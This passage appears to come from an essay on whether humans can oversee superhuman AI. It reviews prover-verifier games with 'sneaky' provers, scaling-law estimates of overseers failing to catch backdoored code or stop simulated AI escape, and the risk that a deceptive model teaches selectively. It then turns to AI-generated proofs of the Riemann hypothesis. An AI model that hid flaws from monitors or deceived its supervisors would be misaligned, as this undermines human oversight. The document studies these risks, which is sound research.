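Kirchner and colleagues then trained a large model, the prover, against a verifier with about a thousandth of its computing power. They rewarded the prover for solutions that the verifier accepted, provided the solutions were correct when it had been told to be helpful and wrong when it had been told to be sneaky. After each round, they trained a new verifier on examples that included the latest sneaky solutions. Over several rounds, the verifiers became harder to fool, and people became better at judging the helpful solutions, even though no person had rated any solution for clarity.

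With this method, the prover gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the scores at 60 per cent for the prover and 80 for the other model. They avoided nearly all of the shortfall by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution so that a verifier could check it. In their tests, on weaker models, the solver scored 57.0 per cent and the rewritten solutions 56.9, whereas a single model trained in roughly the original way scored 22.3. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

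A rewritten solution may have little to do with how the solver found its answer. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the answer is right. In the extreme case, people can rely on a computer-checked proof without understanding any of it. But a supervisor who suspects that a model has a hidden purpose needs to know how the model reached its answer.

The verifier also has to be capable enough. When it had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power, training became unstable and the solutions were poor and hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out badly chosen settings as the cause, but they suspect that a sufficiently limited verifier may be unable to check the work at all. If so, this would be a small-scale version of the no-supervision conclusion, in which the verifier fails because it is not good enough at school arithmetic.

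### How success falls as the gap widens

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how quickly supervision gets worse as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist other models. They gave each model an Elo rating for how well it played each role and compared those ratings with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They used the trends to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a system whose general rating was 400 points higher, a gap at which people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 per cent of the time.

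| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly a killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that a model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the safest, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. At a gap of 400 points, the judge has therefore already lost nearly all the benefit of hearing the arguments, and the estimate for debate falls towards 50 per cent as the gap widens further.

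These estimates include the benefit of supervising in stages, where a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. This can help a great deal in some games, but only if every stage works. If each of five stages succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59 per cent of the time.

The trends behind the debate figure are more encouraging. On the main set of questions, models with higher general ratings were better at judging but no better at persuading judges, so a developer could gain a lot by improving the judge. But in backdoor code, greater strength helped attackers more than overseers, mainly because more of the stronger attackers' hidden flaws worked, though these flaws were no harder to detect.

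The exact percentages deserve little confidence because they come from straight lines fitted to results from simple games, played by models instructed to misbehave. The decline itself is more believable, and it doesn't require concepts foreign to humans. An overseer can miss a flaw in an ordinary Python program even though any programmer could understand the flaw.

### Learning from the model

All these methods help supervisors judge the work of a model that knows more than they do. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that the model should teach its supervisors. In agentic interpretability, a model holds a long conversation with a person, works out what that person knows and finds confusing, and uses that knowledge to help them understand the model.

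They imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might discover that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring. It could give one of its concepts a made-up name, "super_chess_37", then answer the player's questions and set puzzles slightly harder than the player could solve alone. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts had no such teacher, so lessons like these would be a much fairer test of the premise that nobody could teach those concepts to humans.

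Kim and colleagues offer this as a proposal, and their examples are hypothetical. It would be hard to evaluate, because each pupil's questions change the lesson and perhaps nobody could confirm that a superhuman lesson is correct. They suggest measuring whether the pupil gets better at some task, such as finding errors in a model.

The method also depends on the model teaching honestly. A deceptive model could teach a great deal that was true and leave out the part that mattered. Kim and colleagues accept this and recommend examining a model's internal activity directly when the stakes are high. They also suggest altering that activity during the conversation and checking whether the model's explanations fit the changes. They want people to begin while most models still cooperate, although cooperative models need supervision least.

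### Did any of the judges lack a concept?

A defender of the cognitive gap argument could accept all these results and still say that the experiments tested the wrong kind of gap. Khan's judges had not read the story, but they understood every quotation from it. Burns's weak teachers were less able than their students, but they came from the same family of models and had learned from the same kind of text. Vinge's dog, by contrast, would learn nothing about physics from hearing two physicists argue, even if one of them was honest.

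The researchers knew about this limitation. In 2018 few systems were better than people at anything worth debating, so Irving and colleagues proposed replacing "thinks better" with "knows more". Khan and colleagues likewise acknowledge that future models may surpass their supervisors in ways other than having read more.

One reply is that a judge may not need to understand the concept. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters narrow the dispute to a single step, which is roughly that forgetful functors and left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, so the free functor is unique. A judge who doesn't know what a functor is can still see that the conclusion follows.

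Irving and colleagues expected this example to leave readers uneasy and explained where it might fail. It works when people can handle a concept by fixed rules, but people often reason by weighing evidence in ways that nobody has reduced to rules. If a machine weighed evidence in a new way, a debater would first have to convince the judge that the method was sound, which might be impossible.

The novice who judges a game between two copies of AlphaZero is a better answer, because the novice lacks the players' concepts. Go professionals call some groups of stones "thick", meaning roughly that they are strong and influence the rest of the board, and a novice may take years to recognize them. But the novice can still count the score at the end. So a supervisor who lacks the relevant concepts can still judge a dispute if it ends in something the supervisor can check. A game of Go always ends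 this way, but a dispute about whether a new economic policy is wise may never do so.

Burns and colleagues also addressed the worry that their student models had already read human answers to similar questions. They used AlexNet, an image-labelling network from 2012, to teach stronger networks that had learned from pictures without labels. The students did much better than AlexNet, so a weak teacher can draw out knowledge that nobody had put into words for the student. But AlexNet already had the categories it was teaching, so the experiment does not show that supervisors can ask about things they have no concept of.

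Burns and colleagues also suggest having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. Most children of that age have no concept of compound interest or statistical significance, so researchers who know the right answers could ask them to judge debates that depend on these ideas. This would come much closer to reproducing a conceptual gap than hiding a story from an adult does, but it would not test cognitive closure, because the children could learn the ideas within a few years.

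## Machine proofs that people cannot yet follow, 2025 and 2026

Mathematics is a harder test of the cognitive gap argument than a hidden story or a game of Go. Much of it depends on concepts that take able adults years to learn, and by the end of 2026 machines were proving theorems that the best mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, a formula closely tied to the prime numbers, is zero only at points whose real part is exactly ½, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If so, the number of primes below any large number is always close to a known estimate.

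On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof, and he published no paper that a person could read. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, a Chinese news report, counts more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained explanatory comments.

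### Checking without reading

The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof is correct. They had ruled out four possible problems. Experts had already vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics. Dozens of people had compiled the code successfully. To make sure that Alpöge's files did not prove something else under the same name, for instance by changing a definition, volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file and used two independent programs to confirm that it matched the theorem. In case Lean itself had a bug, several other checkers also verified the proof. Two of them have been proved, given the axioms of set theory, never to accept a false proof.

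The people who did this had to understand the statement of the theorem, which takes up a few lines, and have good reason to trust the checkers, but they did not have to follow the proof. They also ran the checks on an inert copy of the proof, so that malicious code hidden in the files could not interfere. A supervisor could do the same with a proof from a machine that was trying to deceive them. The claim that humans cannot check a superhuman mind's work is therefore false for theorems. It may still be true elsewhere, because the method works only when people can state exactly what they want, and no library contains a vetted definition of a fair law or a safe drug.

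Mathematicians could read a rival proof, unlike Alpöge's successful one, but it failed. Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted the 940-page draft, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, on the day of Alpöge's release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) records that readers using AI models reported problems within about eight hours. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) reports that about ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and showed that the argument rested on a step equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis.

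### Twenty-four years of reading

A mathematician who read Lean at ten seconds a line, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would need about 47,000 hours, or nearly 24 years, to read 17 million lines.

Alpöge first said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that three days later he called this figure a "joke", and that the true length is 60,000 pages. At an hour a page, a reasonable pace for research mathematics, that would still take thirty years of full-time reading. But much of the length had nothing to do with difficulty. Alpöge said he found big numbers hilarious and had set out to "lengthmaxx", and he bet that most of the material would turn out to be unnecessary.

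He was right. Volunteers first tried deleting code that the final theorem never used. Jay reports that this removed at most about 8 per cent, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Then on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof in two editions, one compact and one meant to be readable. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) describes a full set of checks that the compact edition passed.

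| What the mathematician reads | Lines of code | Time at ten seconds a line |
|---|---|---|
| The original proof | About 17 million | About 24 years |
| Only its final argument | About 1.1 million | About 19 months |
| The readable edition | About 300,000 | About 5 months |
| The compact edition | About 76,000 | About 5 weeks |

The final argument makes up 6.6 per cent of the original. The rest builds the tools it needs, many of which are established mathematics that nobody had added to Lean's library. A number theorist who already knew them could skip a great deal. Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 ordinary pages, but this calculation uses the joke figure. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 310.

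Within five days, the time needed to read the proof had fallen by a factor of more than 200. The original was incomprehensible mostly because of its length, and it was that long mostly because nobody had tried to shorten it. Long proofs are not new. About a hundred mathematicians spent decades classifying the finite simple groups, the building blocks of symmetry. Their proof fills well over ten thousand journal pages, and few people, if any, have read all of it.

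Reading time is still a poor measure of understanding. The edition meant for people is about four times as long as the compact one, because clear structure takes space. And someone could spend five weeks checking that every line follows from earlier ones without being able to say why the theorem is true.

### What mathematicians can explain so far

McBurnett quotes Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works on computer-checked proof, as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The quote appeared on 24 November, the day before the shorter proof. Buzzard's remark applied to Alpöge too. Alpöge had guided the early work, but he is not an expert in some of the areas of number theory that the argument uses, and he wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

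Explanations followed quickly, though none is complete. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide the day after the release and a 265-page version the day after that, which he wrote with Claude and two other AI systems. The guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a sum over the prime numbers and their powers. It then reduces the inequality to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but does not prove any of them outright.

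McBurnett also lists Rubinstein's 45-page outline of the shortened proof, a 73-page account by Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University that identifies the steps it accepts without proof, and an interactive map by Bartosz Naskręcki with links to the Lean code. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into the main lecture theatre of Cambridge's mathematics department on 1 December for a talk on the proof by the number theorist Jack Thorne. Torres cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that distilling the ideas will take years.

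The gaps in these accounts are labeled. Unlike the dog in Vinge's analogy, which could not even ask the question that television answers, a specialist who reads Rubinstein's guide can say what each of the thirteen hypotheses claims and what would follow from it, without yet knowing how to prove it.

One reason for caution is that AI systems drafted much of this material. OpenAI released both a Lean proof and a written proof for its September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, summarised by Torres, shows that the two do not correspond. A person could study such a written proof for months and learn nothing about why the Lean proof works. AI systems are also not especially good at explaining proofs yet. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician who follows this work closely, calls their record on exposition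 "decidedly mixed", because they tend to dwell on trivialities and rush past the interesting parts.

### Familiar tools across twelve fields

In March 2026 Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prized the Riemann hypothesis partly because they were fairly sure a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The neuroscientist Tony Zador observes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. Such mathematics would have been a good candidate for a concept foreign to humans.

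Zador used Claude to make a map of five computer-checked proofs, including the Riemann proof and Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He divided mathematics into 35 fields by clustering about 30,000 highly cited papers, then assigned each Lean file to a field based on the names of the file and the results in it. One measure, the effective number of fields, is 4 if a proof's steps fall equally into four fields and close to 1 if nearly all of them fall into one. The Riemann proof scored 12, and 29 per cent of its links were between steps in different fields, both the highest of the five.

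The map supports the idea that Claude succeeded by combining tools from many areas, but it could not have shown a new kind of mathematics. All 35 fields come from existing papers, so software would have assigned even a completely new idea to the existing field its file name most resembled. Zador also warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically.

Number theorists' first impressions are better evidence. Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that on "very initial analysis" the proof appears to use the full power of arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a large body of theorems and conjectures that connects number theory with other subjects. Filippo Nuccio, whom Torres cites, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof also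 started from a human idea. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove cases of a similar hypothesis about number systems built from polynomials, and Alpöge was trying to adapt Stepanov's method to whole numbers.

Claude learned its mathematics from human papers and used it to extend a human approach, so it is very far from a mind that formed its concepts independently of human culture. The proof contains new ideas, and specialists may yet find one that resists explanation. But any good theorem has new ideas built from known concepts, and a machine with knowledge of every field could find many such ideas without having any concept that people lack.

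### Machine results that people took up quickly

Some earlier AI proofs were much easier to follow. In late 2025 hobbyists began giving language models the open problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who had posed thousands of them. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, two men in their early twenties posted on Christmas morning what they believed was the first of these problems solved by a model on its own. Within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had solved it in 1977. By 4 January the two men had a genuine solution to a different problem.

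The first major result came on 20 May 2026, on a question Erdős had asked in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A ten-by-ten square grid of 100 points has 180 such pairs. Erdős knew that grids scaled in the right way do slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better than those. An unreleased OpenAI model found arrangements that do much better, using algebraic number theory, a distant subject that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

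Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal two months later, called the construction "intimidating". Yet nine mathematicians explained it in a companion paper with a streamlined human version of the proof. People substantially improved the result within weeks. Four mathematicians also used related techniques to disprove a version of another old conjecture, roughly that a set of numbers cannot have both few different sums and few different products.

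The mathematicians took an idea from a machine and used it to prove something the machine had not proved. That is stronger evidence against the unteachability premise than the lessons in which grandmasters studied AlphaZero's moves and got better at finding the moves it would have chosen.

In August, Anthropic announced a result about the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them lie where Riemann conjectured they all do, and Claude raised this to 67.2 per cent after trying 650 ideas that failed. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* quotes James Maynard of Oxford saying the problem "was in need of a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. He could recognise the idea as new within a week of the announcement. Anthropic says that two of its mathematicians,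 including Alpöge, examined Claude's work to understand how it related to earlier research.

Maynard saw no way for such methods to prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a result of 100 per cent would not have been enough, because there could still be infinitely many exceptions if their share of the total tended to zero. There are infinitely many perfect squares, for example, but they make up only 1,000 of the first million whole numbers, and their share keeps falling towards zero as the numbers get larger.

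By October experts had also worked through an AI proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is weaker than the Riemann hypothesis and says that the zeros of the zeta function stay a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes this proof as an exception, because nobody had worked through most other recent AI proofs. Later that month OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that the computing time needed to solve a logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

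These cases may make human understanding look better than it is, because people absorb the easiest results first. The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis is later and harder than any of them, but it also came without a paper, whereas the unit-distance result came with a paper and a guide by experts. Until number theorists have had a similar guide for some months, nobody can tell how much of their difficulty comes from the ideas and how much from how the proof was presented.

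### What a proof is for

In *After Math*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that an AI has not solved a problem if it provides only a proof that nobody understands. They distinguish a logical proof, a chain of valid steps that a machine can check, from an intelligible proof, which conveys ideas that mathematicians can grasp, share and use to make further progress. The two used to go together, because no one could produce an enormously complicated logical proof without first grasping some of the ideas behind it. Now a machine can produce a logical proof that is not intelligible. They compare such a proof to "42", the answer a computer gives to the question of life, the universe and everything in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

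They accept that the opposite failure, where an argument conveys a grand idea without establishing that it is true, is at least as serious. They think a real solution has to be both correct and intelligible. They point out that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems, wants a proof because it gives "not only certitude, but also understanding".

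After Alpöge's announcement, De Toffoli and Duede added an argument about trust in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In their view, a proof is special because it gives people a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since a reader can in principle check it alone. This argument is weaker against the Riemann proof than it looks, because anyone can rerun the checks and the compact edition is short enough for one determined person to read. Mathematicians also rely on one another's word for results outside their specialities, as De Toffoli and Duede acknowledge.

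Knowing that a result is true can also be very useful even without knowing why. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true". All of those conclusions are now established, and people can use them without knowing why the hypothesis holds. Similarly, an engineer can use a reliable formula without knowing why it works.

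Tao cares about understanding as much as De Toffoli and Duede do, but he does not make it part of the definition of a proof. On the day of Alpöge's release, he ranked three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". The first was a human-readable proof about the Euler equations for idealised fluids, the second was a Navier–Stokes proof with a clear strategy but a rough write-up, and the third was the Riemann proof. He expected the Riemann proof to take some time to digest, but thought having a human author to talk to would help.

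In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians that summer, which McBurnett quotes, Tao had proposed that mathematicians give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting it. By this he means explaining a result, refereeing and publishing it, and eventually finding "its right proof rather than its first proof". He called this last stage the most valuable part of the process. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, similarly suggests giving academic credit for a "motivated explanation".

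Tao (2026) also warned in September, days before OpenAI's announcement, that an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could come too early and spoil it "as a source of further advances". Weather forecasters do not need the solution, but mathematicians wanted the methods they would have to invent to find it, and a machine's answer might remove the reason to invent them. This harm is not inevitable, since the unit-distance result gave people new methods.

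This dispute is about what mathematicians should value and reward, and it has little bearing on what they can understand. De Toffoli and Duede can, without contradiction, call the Riemann proof an empty triumph today and expect an excellent textbook on it in ten years.

### Too long or beyond us

A very long proof may have a short plan. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map on a flat surface, by reducing the problem to well over a thousand cases that a computer could check. Hardly anyone reads the cases, but a student can learn why checking them is enough. If the Riemann proof is like this, number theorists will be able to teach its plan and rely on Lean to check the remaining steps.

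There may also be no short plan. Zador suggests that a theory gives us the feeling of understanding when it is small enough to run in our heads. A proof that nobody could compress that far would never give people this feeling, even if every concept in it were familiar. A machine with a much larger working memory might still take it in as a whole. Humans would then be at a disadvantage because of their limited capacity, not because of cognitive closure.

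A concept closed to humans would instead show up as a particular definition or step, perhaps short enough to write on one page, that mathematicians could check line by line and apply by rule but never learned to use on a new problem. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses and Adriazola's list of steps taken on trust are sensible places to look for one. If the lists get shorter as specialists work through them, that will count against closure. If they don't, the strength of the evidence for closure will depend heavily on how long people have tried, which was two weeks by early December, and on how well the material has been taught.

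Even ten years of failure might only mean that the explanations were bad. A comparison with machines could help rule this out. Suppose a new AI system that knew only standard number theory could learn the difficult idea from a few pages and use it to prove further theorems, while excellent mathematicians could not do so after several years with the same pages. That would suggest the idea is short and can be taught, but not to humans. Nobody has reported such a case. Within ten days of Alpöge's release, Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, had extended his method to families of other number systems, though its result still depends on three published theorems that nobody has checked in Lean. People working with machines can therefore already reuse the method, but it is less clear whether number theorists could have done so without machines.
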